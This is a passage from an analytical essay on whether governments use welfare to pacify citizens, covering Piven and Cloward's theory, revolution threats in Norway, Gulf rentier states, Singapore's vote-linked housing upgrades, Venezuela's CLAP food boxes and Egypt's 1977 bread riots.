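German workers kept their insurance after Bismarck left office, but the American social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought relief for the poor was usually less secure. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), they argued that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder, then cut it when calm returns. In their view, the cuts push people back into badly paid work, and the harsh treatment of those who stay on relief discourages everyone else from seeking it. Their main examples were the 1930s Depression and the 1960s, when riots broke out in American cities and the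 number of families on welfare rose steeply.

If Piven and Cloward were right, relief calms the poor, and officials then have less reason to keep paying for it, so the poor end up neglected. But they did not think that relief had to make people passive. In *The Weight of the Poor* (1966), they had urged activists to sign up everyone who was entitled to welfare. They hoped this would cause a political crisis and force the government to pass a law ending poverty.

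The first part of the theory, that disorder brings relief, has had a mixed reception. Albritton (1979), in *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?*, reexamined the data Piven and Cloward had used and concluded that it did not support a link between disorder and rising welfare rolls. But if the riots worked by frightening Congress, the rolls would have grown in quiet cities as well as riotous ones, and a comparison between places could miss the effect. Most researchers agree with Piven and Cloward on the basic pattern. Fording (2001), in *The Political Response to Black Insurgency*, writes that studies have found that leaders of democracies often respond to mass unrest by expanding welfare, but that most of these studies don't adequately explain why.

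That leaves the motive open. Officials may have been paying for calm because they were frightened, or the riots may have drawn their attention to a real grievance, which they then treated like any other complaint from voters. The welfare rolls would grow either way. Piven and Cloward relied heavily on timing to show the purpose of relief, which is weaker evidence than Bismarck's own account of his aims.

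The welfare rolls were also growing for other reasons. In 1968 and 1969, for example, the Supreme Court struck down state rules used to turn applicants away, including a ban on aid to mothers who lived with a man. Piven and Cloward could reply that the movement that brought people into the streets also encouraged poor people to go to court.

The second part of the theory, that governments cut relief once calm returns, fits the years after the riots less well. The big riots had ended by the early 1970s, but food stamps became available nationwide in 1974, and Congress created a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975. Inflation did reduce the value of cash welfare payments without any politician having to vote for a cut. But Congress did not abolish the main cash program, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, until 1996, more than 20 years after the big riots ended, which is a long delay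 if officials were paying only for calm.

### Did fear of revolution build welfare states?

Paster (2013), in *Business and Welfare State development*, asks the same question about employers, who often have to pay for social programs. He follows German employers over time, with shorter comparisons to Sweden and the United States. He argues that employers support new social programs when revolutionaries threaten capitalism, because they want stability. When the only threat comes from reformers who might win, employers try to keep the programs small. This implies that the German socialists gave up one source of pressure on employers when they turned to reform, although by then they had millions of votes to use instead.

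Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, study what happened after the Russian Revolution of 1917, most closely in Norway, where parliament had voted down an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915. In 1919 the Norwegian Labor Party joined the Comintern, Moscow's international organization of revolutionary parties, and parliament passed the eight-hour day the same year. In their summary, *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, they quote the head of the employers' federation, who said the federation used to fight such demands by every means and now had to give up some of its old principles. The prime minister said in 1920 that people were expecting "the hardest of civil wars".

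Rasmussen and Knutsen then compared countries around the world. They measured the threat of revolution by whether Moscow had invited a country's radicals to join the Comintern, and whether workers and soldiers had formed revolutionary councils. Countries under greater threat cut working hours more, even after allowing for economic growth, experience of war and the strength of moderate socialists. They still had shorter hours at the end of the Cold War, perhaps because their new Communist parties kept the threat alive. Rasmussen and Knutsen offer fear as only part of the explanation, since the First World War had changed much else, and a country whose workers looked ready for revolution may have been about to win shorter hours anyway. Researchers have also found that threats drive welfare spending in oil states.

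The Norwegian elite also repressed radicals, as Bismarck had done, but it gave workers much more than he did. Besides the eight-hour day, parliament adopted proportional representation in 1919, because the old system had given socialists far fewer seats than their share of the vote warranted. The Conservative politician Fredrik Stang said the choice was "between electoral reform or revolution and civil war". These concessions were meant to pacify workers, but they gave workers free time and more power in parliament, the opposite of what the bread-and-circuses argument predicts. By 1923 the fear of revolution had faded and politicians dropped the proposals they had not yet passed, but workers kept the eight-hour day and the new voting system.

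## The Gulf monarchies: welfare paid for by oil

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman have supported their citizens with oil and gas money for decades. They are the closest existing model of an economy whose wealth doesn't come from most citizens' work. Hertog (2013) reports in *Back to the 70s* that only 6.5 percent of working-age Saudis had a private-sector job in 2011, compared with more than half in rich countries without oil. All private wages in Saudi Arabia, including those of foreigners, equaled about 7 percent of the economy's output, compared with a normal 40 to 50 percent in rich countries. Most Saudis with a job worked for the state, and Hertog estimates that perhaps half of what the state spent on wages went to employees it didn't need. The state collected almost no taxes. Schools and hospitals were free, and water, electricity and gasoline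 sold for less than they cost to produce.

The Gulf is an imperfect model for an AI economy because people still do the work. In 2010 foreigners held more than 5 million private-sector jobs in Saudi Arabia, at an average wage of about 1,000 riyals ($270) a month. Like the farmers who grew Rome's grain, they get little of what the state gives its citizens. Necessities are also expensive to provide, so the Gulf shows what happens when a state can afford to give them away, rather than when they become cheap.

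There is little doubt that the ruling families control the supply. Under British administration, they received a third of Gulf oil revenue, and *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) cites research suggesting that the share may still be similar.

### Two predictions about oil money

Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than taxes on its people's work. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out the standard theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). A government that lives on taxes needs its people's cooperation, and they can ask for a say in government in return. A government with oil can skip the taxes and offer jobs, schools and cheap fuel instead of a say. Gray, in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, sums up the theory as the claim that pressures from society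 are "bought off" with oil money. The rulers also use the money to win over merchants and pay for police.

Other researchers, including Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, have built mathematical models that predict rulers with oil money will neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain the two reasons behind this prediction. First, a ruler who lives on taxes gains when people are healthy and educated, because they earn more and pay more tax, but a ruler who lives on oil gains much less. Second, educated people with some money are better at organizing against him, and Aristotle thought something similar about tyrants. The "intelligence curse" is a recent version of this argument, applied to the owners of AI.

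### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea didn't

Eibl and Hertog begin with two countries that each fit one of the predictions. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and neither had changed rulers since that decade. In Oman under Sultan Qaboos, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil money, it fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

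The comparison is a little unfair because Oman has exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's boom began only in the 1990s. Eibl and Hertog also call the second pair of figures infant mortality, so the two pairs may not measure the same thing. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had been rich in oil for well over a decade, and its people had benefited little.

Oil income alone didn't make Oman's government generous either. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, refused to share the new income. In 1968 he budgeted 75 percent of spending for defense, 1.3 percent for health and 0.8 percent for education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". Meanwhile, rebels in the southern region of Dhofar had become Marxist and set out to free the whole country, and a second group was organizing in the cities. In July 1970 Qaboos and his British backers overthrew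 Said. The number of schools rose from 3 that year to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29.

British records show that Qaboos and the diplomats both thought development was necessary to prevent a revolution. This evidence of motive is almost as direct as Bismarck's speeches. It is less clear how much the schools and clinics did to end the rebellion. A 1970 British dispatch reported that civilian government was starting to win Dhofaris back to the sultan. But Qaboos was also building a large army. In 1975 he spent 45 percent of a much bigger budget on defense and security, and Iran gave him military help. His forces defeated the rebels by 1976.

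To see whether other oil rulers had behaved like Qaboos, Eibl and Hertog compared countries around the world from 1950 onward. They used expert ratings to identify when an organized movement with mass support became a substantial threat to a regime. They separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted to secede.

The hard part was to estimate what would have happened without the threat. They used a method called generalized synthetic control, which builds an imaginary version of each threatened country out of data from countries that faced no such threat. First they estimated trends that the unthreatened countries shared, such as the worldwide spread of schooling, while allowing for things like war and the growth of cities. Then they used the years before the threat to estimate how strongly the threatened country followed each trend. Carrying the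 trends forward gave them a forecast for the same country without the threat, and the gap between the forecast and what really happened is the estimated effect. This is how secondary school enrollment changed, on average, over the 15 years after a threat appeared:

| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| To take over the government | +15.0 percentage points (9 countries) | −0.5 (13 countries) |
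| To break away | +0.4 (4 countries) | −5.5 (6 countries) |

The two small numbers are indistinguishable from zero. In oil-rich countries where a movement threatened to take over the government, access to health care and good schools also became more equal, according to estimates based on 14 countries for health care and 16 for schools. Eibl and Hertog say this is because an oil ruler can pay for both soldiers and schools, while a poorer one has to choose. They think separatists are harder to win over because they want their own government.

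The enrollment estimate is based on only nine countries, and threats don't arise at random. A country with a strong left-wing movement may also have had people demanding schools for other reasons. Consistent with this, the effect appears for left-wing movements but not for the mixed group of religious and fascist ones. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat give less than rulers without oil, so part of the neglect theory remains untested. School enrollment is evidence of how rulers responded to a threat, but we can't use it to tell whether their subjects became quieter, especially since these rulers also increased repression.

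Still, the study does much to explain when rulers will pacify people with welfare and when they will neglect them. Oil rulers tend to be generous when they fear a revolution. More hopefully, Oman's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government kept paying for schools and clinics. Piven and Cloward thought American officials did the opposite once the poor were calm. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programs are hard to reverse partly because taking them away gives opponents something to rally around.

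### Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in 2011

The Arab uprisings, which began in Tunisia in December 2010, frightened the Gulf's rulers, and they responded by spending money. In February and March 2011 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia decreed about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits, more than the government's 2007 budget. The decrees promised 500,000 homes, 60,000 new security posts, a minimum wage for state employees and 2,000 riyals ($533) a month for job seekers for up to a year. In 2012 the government said it had hired 299,000 Saudis that year, about as many as in the previous decade.

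Saudi Arabia stayed mostly quiet, except for Shia towns in the Eastern Province, and Hertog attributes much of this to the spending. He cites surveys in which the share of young Saudis who thought the country was going in the right direction rose from 60 percent in 2011 to 76 percent in 2012. This is weak evidence, because the later survey covered only 250 young people in three cities, interviewed face to face in a country that jails critics. Hertog expected the effect to wear off as people came to see the new benefits as something the state owed them.

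The timing is a bigger problem for the idea that money bought the calm. Activists had called for a "day of rage" in early March. By then the king had announced only the first $36 billion, according to the New York Times' *No Tipping Point Yet* (2011), and hardly any of it could have reached people. Large protests never materialized, and most of the $130 billion came afterward.

People also stayed home because the government banned demonstrations and the country's highest religious body called them un-Islamic. In *Is it Always Good to be King?*, Al-Rasheed (2015) argues that such religious rulings worked mainly because the police enforced them. When Muhammad al-Wadani called for demonstrations, the authorities imprisoned him and expected his tribe to disown him in the media.

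Al-Rasheed also thinks Saudis were too divided to protest together. Shia crowds in Qatif and Awamiyya demanded the release of political prisoners, and smaller groups in the Sunni town of Buraydah demanded the release of men held without trial. Although their demands were much the same, the two groups never joined forces. The government called the Shia protesters agents of Iran and the Buraydah prisoners terrorists. Later, the wars in Syria, Libya and Yemen made many Saudis who had welcomed the uprisings reconsider.

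Saudis remained interested in politics. Weeks after the uprisings began, reformers circulated four petitions asking for a constitutional monarchy and an elected assembly. Al-Rasheed describes a large group of young people who avoided open opposition and hoped for scholarships and good jobs, which does look like they were being bought off. But they also campaigned online about corruption, hospitals and prisoners. After other Gulf states announced pay rises, one popular campaign used the slogan "the salary is not enough".

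In early 2011 Kuwait's ruler also gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and more than a year of free staple foods, officially to celebrate the anniversaries of independence and of liberation from Iraq. Young people began demonstrating outside parliament in February, and the crowds grew. In November about a hundred protesters stormed the parliament building. The next week tens of thousands of people rallied to demand the resignation of the prime minister, a nephew of the emir. He resigned on November 28.

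*Kuwait's Black Monday* (Coates Ulrichsen, 2011) traces the anger to a corruption scandal. Prosecutors were investigating 16 members of parliament, almost a third of those elected, for allegedly taking $350 million from the government in return for votes. The constitutional court ruled that opposition members couldn't question the prime minister, and the crowd broke into parliament the next day. If the allegations were true, the government's attempt to buy off the public's representatives made the public angrier.

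The difference between the two countries probably came from their politics, not the size of the payments. Saudi Arabia's $130 billion was roughly $7,000 for each of its 19 million or so citizens, about twice the Kuwaiti grant, though it was spread over several years and far from equally. Kuwaitis had elected a parliament since 1963 and were used to opposing the government in public. Police there had beaten demonstrators and members of parliament in December 2010, but opposition was still much safer than in Saudi Arabia. Kuwaitis took the money and went on protesting, as German workers had taken Bismarck's insurance and gone on voting for the socialists.

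In Bahrain, the king promised every family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, about $2,650, a few days before a mass uprising began in February 2011. Most of the protesters came from the Shia majority, which had long complained of discrimination. The government crushed the uprising by force, with Saudi troops in the country to support it. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos responded to smaller protests about work and corruption by promising 50,000 state jobs and a monthly payment to the unemployed, and by dismissing ministers. The protests faded, but he had also used arrests, so it is unclear how much the jobs and payments contributed.

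### Are satisfied citizens more obedient?

Gengler (2016), in *The Political Economy of Sectarianism in the Gulf*, tested the rentier theory on individuals, using surveys from Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain between 2013 and 2016. Interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with their economic situation and whether citizens should always support the state's decisions, even when they disagree. In Bahrain, they asked about trust in government institutions instead of support for the state's decisions. As the theory predicts, more satisfied people were more deferential in Qatar and Kuwait, and more trusting of government institutions in Bahrain. There was no link in Oman.

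Gengler then separated people by how much they prioritized security and stability over goals such as economic growth or having more say in decisions. In Qatar, among people who didn't mention stability as a priority, those with low economic satisfaction had a 39 percent chance of strongly agreeing that citizens should always support the state, compared with 62 percent for those with high satisfaction. Among people who put stability first, economic satisfaction made little difference. Even the least satisfied of them had a 64 percent chance of strongly agreeing, about the same as highly satisfied people who didn't mention stability.

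If fear can keep people quiet, a ruler can spend less on benefits. Gengler argues that Gulf governments have a reason to exaggerate threats, or even create them, but that this can backfire. Bahrain's rulers warned Sunnis that Iran was behind the 2011 uprising, and some Sunnis then criticized the king for being too soft on the protesters.

These surveys are the most direct test of the effect premise in the Gulf, but they don't prove it. The researchers didn't vary people's benefits and measure the effect, and people who already like their rulers may be more cheerful about their finances. Some respondents may also have told interviewers what they thought was safe. Other research that Gengler and colleagues summarize found many comfortable Gulf citizens in opposition groups, including more than a hundred interviewed by one researcher. Benefits probably make many people more accepting of the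 government, but they clearly don't work on everyone.

### When a payment makes things worse

A small payment may be worse than none if the danger is civil war. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) built a mathematical model of a government that can share its oil income with people who might take up arms. Sharing has two opposite effects, as Brookings' *Cash for peace?* explains. It leaves the government with less money, so there is less to win by seizing power, but it also gives the opposition money to fight with.

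Suppose a government receives $1 billion a year from oil, and a rebel group would need $50 million to arm itself. If the government gives the group's region $50 million, the rebels can now afford a war, and the prize for winning is still $950 million. If the government gives away $900 million, the rebels could easily afford to fight, but the prize would be only $100 million. In the model, small transfers can therefore start a conflict that large ones would prevent. A government that tries to avoid war with a small pilot program, planning to expand it later, could cause one instead.

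Cordella and Onder also find that payments to individuals prevent conflict better than payments to regional governments, because rebels would have to collect the money from each household. Regional governments can do more with the money in other ways, such as building roads and clinics. But in their model, some of the transfers that look best in advance aren't in the government's interest when it is time to pay, so people have no reason to believe it will pay them.

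Sharing revenue has had mixed results. A deal to share it helped end the war in Aceh, Indonesia, in 2005. In Colombia, a 1991 reform sent more money to local governments, and guerrillas and paramilitaries took some of it to pay for fighting. The model is about armed groups rather than ordinary protest, so it doesn't explain the crowds in Kuwait, who could have marched on parliament without the 1,000 dinars each.

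### Cuts and new taxes

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and since 2015 the Gulf governments have raised the price of fuel, water and electricity and introduced taxes. If benefits had kept people quiet, cutting them should have led to protests and renewed demands for a say in government. That happened in some places but not others.

In January 2016 Bahrain's government raised fuel prices by 60 percent with nine hours' notice. Bahrainis were poorer than Kuwaitis and had more to lose, yet they only complained on social media. When members of parliament wanted to question the finance minister, the interior minister visited them, and parliament soon changed its rules to make questioning ministers harder. In Kuwait, parliament fought the government's cuts, and in April oil workers went on strike for three days, their first strike in twenty years.

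Gengler attributes the difference to events in Bahrain since 2011. Shia opponents of the government risked prison or the loss of their citizenship. Many Sunnis didn't want to join anything that looked like Shia opposition, and some blamed the shortage of money on the Shia and Iran. Bahrainis therefore lost benefits and political power at the same time. Buying people off doesn't easily explain this, since the government was paying less and getting more obedience. Fear explains it better, and people who relied on the state for a job or a home would also have lost those if they lost their citizenship.

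Gengler and colleagues studied which benefits citizens would be willing to give up in Qatar, where oil and gas exports brought in more than $175,000 per citizen in 2018. In a 2016 survey, they asked citizens to choose between randomly assembled pairs of benefits. This forced people to set priorities, since most called nearly every benefit essential when asked directly. People were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a pair that included free education, 9 points more likely if it included free health care and 8 points more likely if it included free water and electricity. Government jobs added only 4 points, and free land made no difference. People were 18 points less likely to choose a pair that included a marriage allowance, and 9 points less likely if it included freedom from taxes.

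The researchers think Qataris preferred services that everyone gets because they know that land and the best jobs go to people with connections. These services also give officials the least power over Qataris as individuals. An official can easily hold up one man's application for land, but it is harder to cut off his electricity without an obvious reason.

In 2017 the researchers asked which of four measures would be the most acceptable way to close a budget deficit. About 30 percent chose a new tax on goods and services, 23 percent lower allowances, 12 percent paying for water and electricity, and 7 percent lower public salaries. Another 27 percent rejected all four, though interviewers hadn't offered that as an answer. Poorer people were less willing to accept a tax. The tax was a surprising top choice, because freedom from taxes is supposed to be central to the bargain with the ruler.

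Governments have since taken away a lot of this support. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. But it also started monthly cash payments to poorer households, and in 2017 it restored allowances for state employees that it had cut the year before, so it was still paying to keep some people content. In Oman, hundreds of people protested about unemployment in 2021, and the new sultan promised jobs, as Qaboos had done ten years earlier. In 2025 Oman became the first Gulf monarchy to pass a personal income tax, which is due to start in 2028 and will apply only to high earners.

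The most important loss has been the promise of a government job. *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* (Hertog, 2023) reports that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia can no longer count on one the way their parents could. They have to compete for private jobs with migrants who accept much lower pay. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) argues that these young people have become a political class of their own, and that their exclusion helps explain unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Some labor organizations that represent them have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers.

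*Reforms or deforms* (2025) reports that even in the much richer United Arab Emirates, citizens said they were anxious about shrinking benefits and insecure private jobs. They felt that the government was doing more for foreigners than before, and some feared that citizens and foreigners would trade places. This may be an early sign of neglect, because a ruler who can attract skilled and wealthy foreigners needs his own citizens less. But Gulf citizens still receive far more from the state than most people in the world do.

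### What citizens gave up

Most people in the Gulf had never had the power to choose their government, so they couldn't lose it. The clearest case of people giving up power for oil money is that of Kuwait's merchants, a small group of rich men. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on the merchants for income, and in 1938 the merchants won an elected council, which lasted only a few months. Jill Crystal argued in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that after the oil money arrived, the merchants stayed out of politics in return for a share of the money.

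But the wider Kuwaiti public gained power in the oil era. The 1962 constitution created an elected parliament, which later helped choose an emir and forced a prime minister to answer questions. The rulers suspended parliament twice in the twentieth century, and in May 2024 the emir suspended it again, for up to four years. No protests like those of 2011 followed. Kuwaitis may have been tired of the constant fights between parliament and the government, or afraid of the arrests that came with the suspension. Their benefits were generous in both years, so they can't explain why people protested in 2011 but not in 2024.

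Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its experience was very different. By 1969, when it discovered a major oil field, its governments had answered to parliament for more than eighty years and women had been able to vote for more than fifty. The state now owns one of the largest investment funds in the world, built from oil income, and parliament decides how much of the money to spend each year. Norwegians have free hospitals and universities, but they still pay high taxes and vote governments out. Norway was also richer and better educated than the Gulf states when it found oil, so the comparison can't prove that democracy made the difference. But it shows that people can live partly on oil money without losing control of the government that distributes it.

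## Housing, food and water given on conditions

Qataris preferred free schools and electricity to grants of land, which officials can easily delay. Governments elsewhere have openly used such discretion to win votes. In Singapore the ruling party told voters that loyal neighborhoods would get better housing sooner, and in Venezuela party workers who helped control the supply of cheap food also checked who had voted. Cheap food can also put a ruler at risk, as in Egypt, where bread has been made so cheap that he can't safely raise the price.

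### Singapore's upgrading queue

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959. A year after taking office, it set up the Housing and Development Board, which cleared squatter villages and moved people into high-rise blocks. By 1985, more than 80 percent of the population lived in the board's 500,000 flats, which made up nearly 90 percent of the country's homes, according to *From ‘Ghetto to Condo’* (Meyers, 2025). The board evicted people who fell behind on the rent and barred some from applying for a flat over offenses as small as littering.

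Most residents went on to buy their flats on 99-year leases from the state. The sociologist Chua Beng Huat argues on Academia.sg that this is long-term renting with all the rent due upfront. Leaseholders can sell the rest of the lease, so the condition of the estate affects their savings as well as their comfort.

In the early 1990s the government began to renovate older estates. Builders added rooms and balconies to the flats, redecorated the blocks and put gardens between them. Residents voted on each plan in a secret ballot, and work went ahead only if at least 75 percent agreed. In the 1991 election, the PAP's share of the vote fell to 61 percent, its lowest since independence, and the opposition won four seats. In April 1992 the prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, announced that the order of renovation would depend partly on how strongly each area supported the PAP.

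Two days before the January 1997 election, Goh (1996), in *Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong at the Completion Ceremony*, told residents of a newly renovated estate, "The stronger your support, the further ahead you will be in the queue." He said every constituency would get its turn eventually. But even within a PAP constituency, he said, members of parliament would know which precincts (groups of four to seven blocks) supported them most, and those would usually come first.

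The party could do this without seeing individual ballots, because it could reward small areas according to their vote totals. But rewarding whole areas was a clumsy way to influence individual voters. A PAP supporter in a precinct that leaned toward the opposition would wait as long as the neighbors who outvoted her. One vote among hundreds of households was unlikely to move the precinct up the queue, so a voter who cared only about her own flat had little reason to change sides unless she thought her neighbors would too.

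Goh defended the policy by saying that renovation was part of the PAP's program, so people who voted against the program could hardly complain if they didn't get it. He argued that the money came from budget surpluses that good government had produced, so anyone who wanted a share while voting for the opposition was "free riding", like a worker who gets the pay rises a union wins without joining the union. He also said that American politicians rewarded their supporters too, and that good government would last only if people had a reason to vote for it.

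The comparison with a union is weak, because a worker who stays out pays no dues, while opposition voters paid the same taxes as everyone else. Goh anticipated this objection and answered that even if the money belonged to the people, they still had to queue for it. American politicians do steer projects toward their supporters, as he said, but few Americans live in government-built homes, and the party in power there changes often enough that voters on the losing side can expect their turn. Dawn quotes a harsher version of his message, in which estates that chose the opposition would be left behind and "become slums".

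### Did the promise win votes?

In 1997 the PAP's share of the vote rose to 65 percent and it won 81 of the 83 seats, including two it had lost in 1991. This was the party's first recovery in four elections, according to *Parliamentary General Election 1997*. Two days after the vote, Goh (1997) said in *Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong* that PAP members of parliament would study the results and favor the precincts that had strongly supported them.

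In the same speech, though, he said it was "not just the promise of upgrading" that had won back the two seats. He gave much of the credit to the candidates, who had gone to Chinese-language schools and could talk to working-class voters in their own dialects. The party also had friendly newspapers and new constituency boundaries that suited it, and it faced a divided opposition that contested fewer than half the seats. We can't tell from the national result how much of the gain came from housing.

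Hougang and Potong Pasir, the two constituencies that had stayed with the opposition, are a better test because they had the most to gain by switching. The PAP offered them renovation again in 2006 but lost both by wider margins than in 2001, according to the blog post *No change in upgrading policy* (2006). The government said it would still put them last in line for renovation.

That May, researchers telephoned 985 adults for the Institute of Policy Studies' *Post-Election Survey* (2006) and asked how much each of eleven issues mattered to them in the election. Upgrading came last, with an average of 2.6 out of 5, while efficient government came first with 4.4. Upgrading mattered more to the poorest households (2.8) than to the richest (2.2). People rated the fairness of linking upgrading to votes at only 2.7. Some may not have wanted to admit that upgrading could sway them, and about half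 of those interviewed hadn't voted. But the answers fit what happened in Hougang and Potong Pasir.

By then the most popular improvement was a lift that stopped at every floor, which mattered most to old people on floors the lift had skipped. The state paid at least 75 percent of a citizen's bill. In 2009 the government agreed to include the two opposition constituencies earlier than planned, according to The Straits Times' *Potong Pasir, Hougang to get lift upgrading* (2009). An opposition official welcomed this as proof that the government now chose blocks by criteria such as their age. But the law professor Eugene Tan told Channel NewsAsia (2009) that the practice of trading upgrading for votes continued in a subtler form.

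Later evidence supports Tan. Diao, Sing and Zhang (2024), in *The political economy of public housing upgrading programs*, matched renovation projects from 2010 to 2016 with election dates, constituency boundaries and flat resale prices. The number of projects in PAP constituencies rose significantly in the quarter before a general election. When the board chose a block for renovation, the blocks around it became less likely to be chosen later, and their prices fell by 1.9 percent more in opposition constituencies than in PAP ones. For the owner of a flat worth 400,000 Singapore dollars in one of these blocks, being in an opposition constituency meant losing an extra 7,600 dollars, though few people would have known the figure.

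The opposition has still grown since the 1990s. It won nearly 40 percent of the vote in 2011 and ten seats in 2020. *Singapore voters seek stability as Trump roils global trade* (Heijmans, 2025) calls the 2020 result a breakout. The PAP won the latest election, in May 2025, with 65.6 percent of the vote and 87 of the 97 seats, and the Workers' Party kept its ten, according to International IDEA's *Ruling party retains supermajority in general election* (2025).

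Most PAP voters seem to have other reasons for supporting it. After the 2015 election, the political scientist Bridget Welsh asked a random sample of Singaporeans what mattered most in their vote. Seventy-one percent named the parties, their leaders or the candidates, 10 percent named government benefits, and 2 percent said they were afraid to vote against the government. Fearful people might not admit it to an interviewer, but the PAP has made a poor city rich, which is enough to explain most of its votes.

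Detentions, rather than housing, destroyed the opposition in the first place. In 1963, when the housing board was three years old, British, Malayan and Singaporean forces detained 130 left-wing figures, including many leaders of the PAP's strongest rival, which never recovered. Thirty years later, the upgrading queue made it slightly harder for voters to build a new opposition.

### Venezuela's food boxes

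In 2016, as Venezuela's economy collapsed and basic foods disappeared from shops, Nicolás Maduro's government began selling boxes of food at a tiny fraction of their cost through neighborhood committees known by their Spanish initials, CLAP. Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018) reports that Maduro introduced an electronic identity card, the *carnet de la patria* (homeland card), at the end of that year. By the 2018 presidential election, more than 16 million people, over half the population, had one. They often needed it to get a food box, subsidized medicine or a cash bonus.

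In Venezuela's 2017 regional elections, the ruling party set up booths called red points next to polling stations and people had to renew their cards at these booths, according to the Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela’s Elections*. Caracas Chronicles' *No Food for You… If You Don’t Vote for Us* (2018) describes how party activists in a large red tent scanned voters' cards during the local elections that December. Their database showed who had not yet voted and what benefits those people received. Organizers could then go and urge them to vote, the Miami Herald explains.

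The scan recorded whether people had voted but not whom they had voted for, which the law keeps secret. Venezuelans had good reason to distrust that law. In 2004, officials under Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez, circulated the names of several million people who had signed petitions to remove him. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez, 2011) matched the list with household surveys and found that signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent after it came out. A person who remembered that list might vote for Maduro to be safe, even if nobody could see the ballot.

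*The Maduro Diet*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes a survey in which 83 percent of Maduro's supporters said government food boxes were their main source of food, compared with 14 percent of independents. Seventy-three percent of his supporters had three meals a day, compared with 54 percent of independents. These differences don't show that the boxes won him votes. Officials may have sent more boxes to people who already supported him, as governments in Argentina, India and Mexico have done with their gifts, and hungry people may have told interviewers what they thought would keep the boxes coming.

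Better evidence of the government's aims comes from the state of Barinas, where the opposition seemed to have narrowly won the governorship in November 2021, but a court ordered a new election for January 2022. Nobody had expected a second vote, so Rodríguez (2023) could treat it as a natural experiment in *How Clientelism Works*. He found that voters in Barinas became more likely to receive food packages than a control group of voters. The government was evidently using food to compete for votes. It still lost by about 14 percentage points, although it might have lost by more without the extra packages.

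The pressure also had limits even when the party could see what people were doing. The main opposition parties boycotted the presidential election of May 2018, so people could defy the government by staying at home, and the party could detect that through the card. In Antímano, a poor district of Caracas where it had been strong, the ruling party told the people in charge of the food boxes to bring in voters, and told each local activist to bring 30 instead of the usual ten. Caracas Chronicles' *May 20* (2018) reports that they didn't manage it. Even on the official figures, fewer than half the country's registered voters took part.

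The July 2024 presidential election gave the clearest sign of what Venezuelans thought in private. The opposition collected printed tallies from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, and these gave its candidate, Edmundo González, about 67 percent of the vote. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, and police arrested around 2,000 people in the protests that followed. After eight years of food boxes, most Venezuelans still cared about politics and had not traded their support for food, as one would expect if they took the boxes because they depended on them. They voted against the government once they thought they could remove it, and it stayed in power by falsifying the count and using force.

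### Why the boxes depended on scarcity

A box of rice, pasta and cooking oil gives the person who delivers it little power over people who can buy the same things nearby. In Caracas Chronicles' *Freedom of Choice Starts at the Stomach* (2021), a woman called Ingrid said she used to buy whatever she wanted at a supermarket, but now had to take what the government sent. About a third of Venezuelans were short of food in 2019, and in 2020 only 38 percent of households got a box every month.

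Those missing boxes may have strengthened the government's hold on people. If everyone had received a box on the first of every month, they would have come to see it as a right, as Hertog expected Saudis to do with their new benefits. Because deliveries were irregular, families could suspect that a missed box was a punishment. One man in Caracas said that getting one was political. But some boxes went missing because the state was short of money or because they were stolen. Aponte Blank (2020), in *El CLAP y la Gran Corrupción del siglo XXI en Venezuela*, treats the program as a case of both huge corruption and favors for votes, so at least some of the people who kept it going wanted to get rich.

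From 2019 the government relaxed its controls on prices and dollars, and food returned to the shops. Anyone with dollars, often sent by relatives abroad, could now buy food there, so only people without dollars still depended on the committee.

The card has since become a much larger system. Venezuelans still need it to get food boxes, according to a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) that draws on a 2025 household survey. The database includes information on people's relatives, neighbors, friends and bank transactions, which lets officials map the contacts even of people who never registered. The ruling party, not a government agency, is the registered owner of the website. In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro and took him to New York. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and inherited the food boxes, the card and the database.

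### Egypt's bread

On January 17, 1977, an Egyptian minister told parliament that the government would save 500 million pounds by canceling subsidies on more than 25 basic products, including bread, cooking oil, sugar and tea, according to Egyptian Streets' *45 Years On Remembering the Egyptian Bread Intifada* (2022). The next morning, workers from Helwan, an industrial suburb of Cairo, marched in protest. Students joined them, and protests broke out in cities from Alexandria to Aswan. Crowds chanted that they already wore burlap and now the government was taking their bread. They attacked police stations and government offices and ransacked President Anwar Sadat's country houses, according to Al-Monitor (2014).

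The army and police killed dozens of people. But within two days Sadat promised to keep the subsidies, as MERIP's *On the Breadline in Sisi's Egypt* (2017) recounts. MERIP adds that street protests have since blocked cuts in Morocco, Tunisia, Jordan and Yemen.

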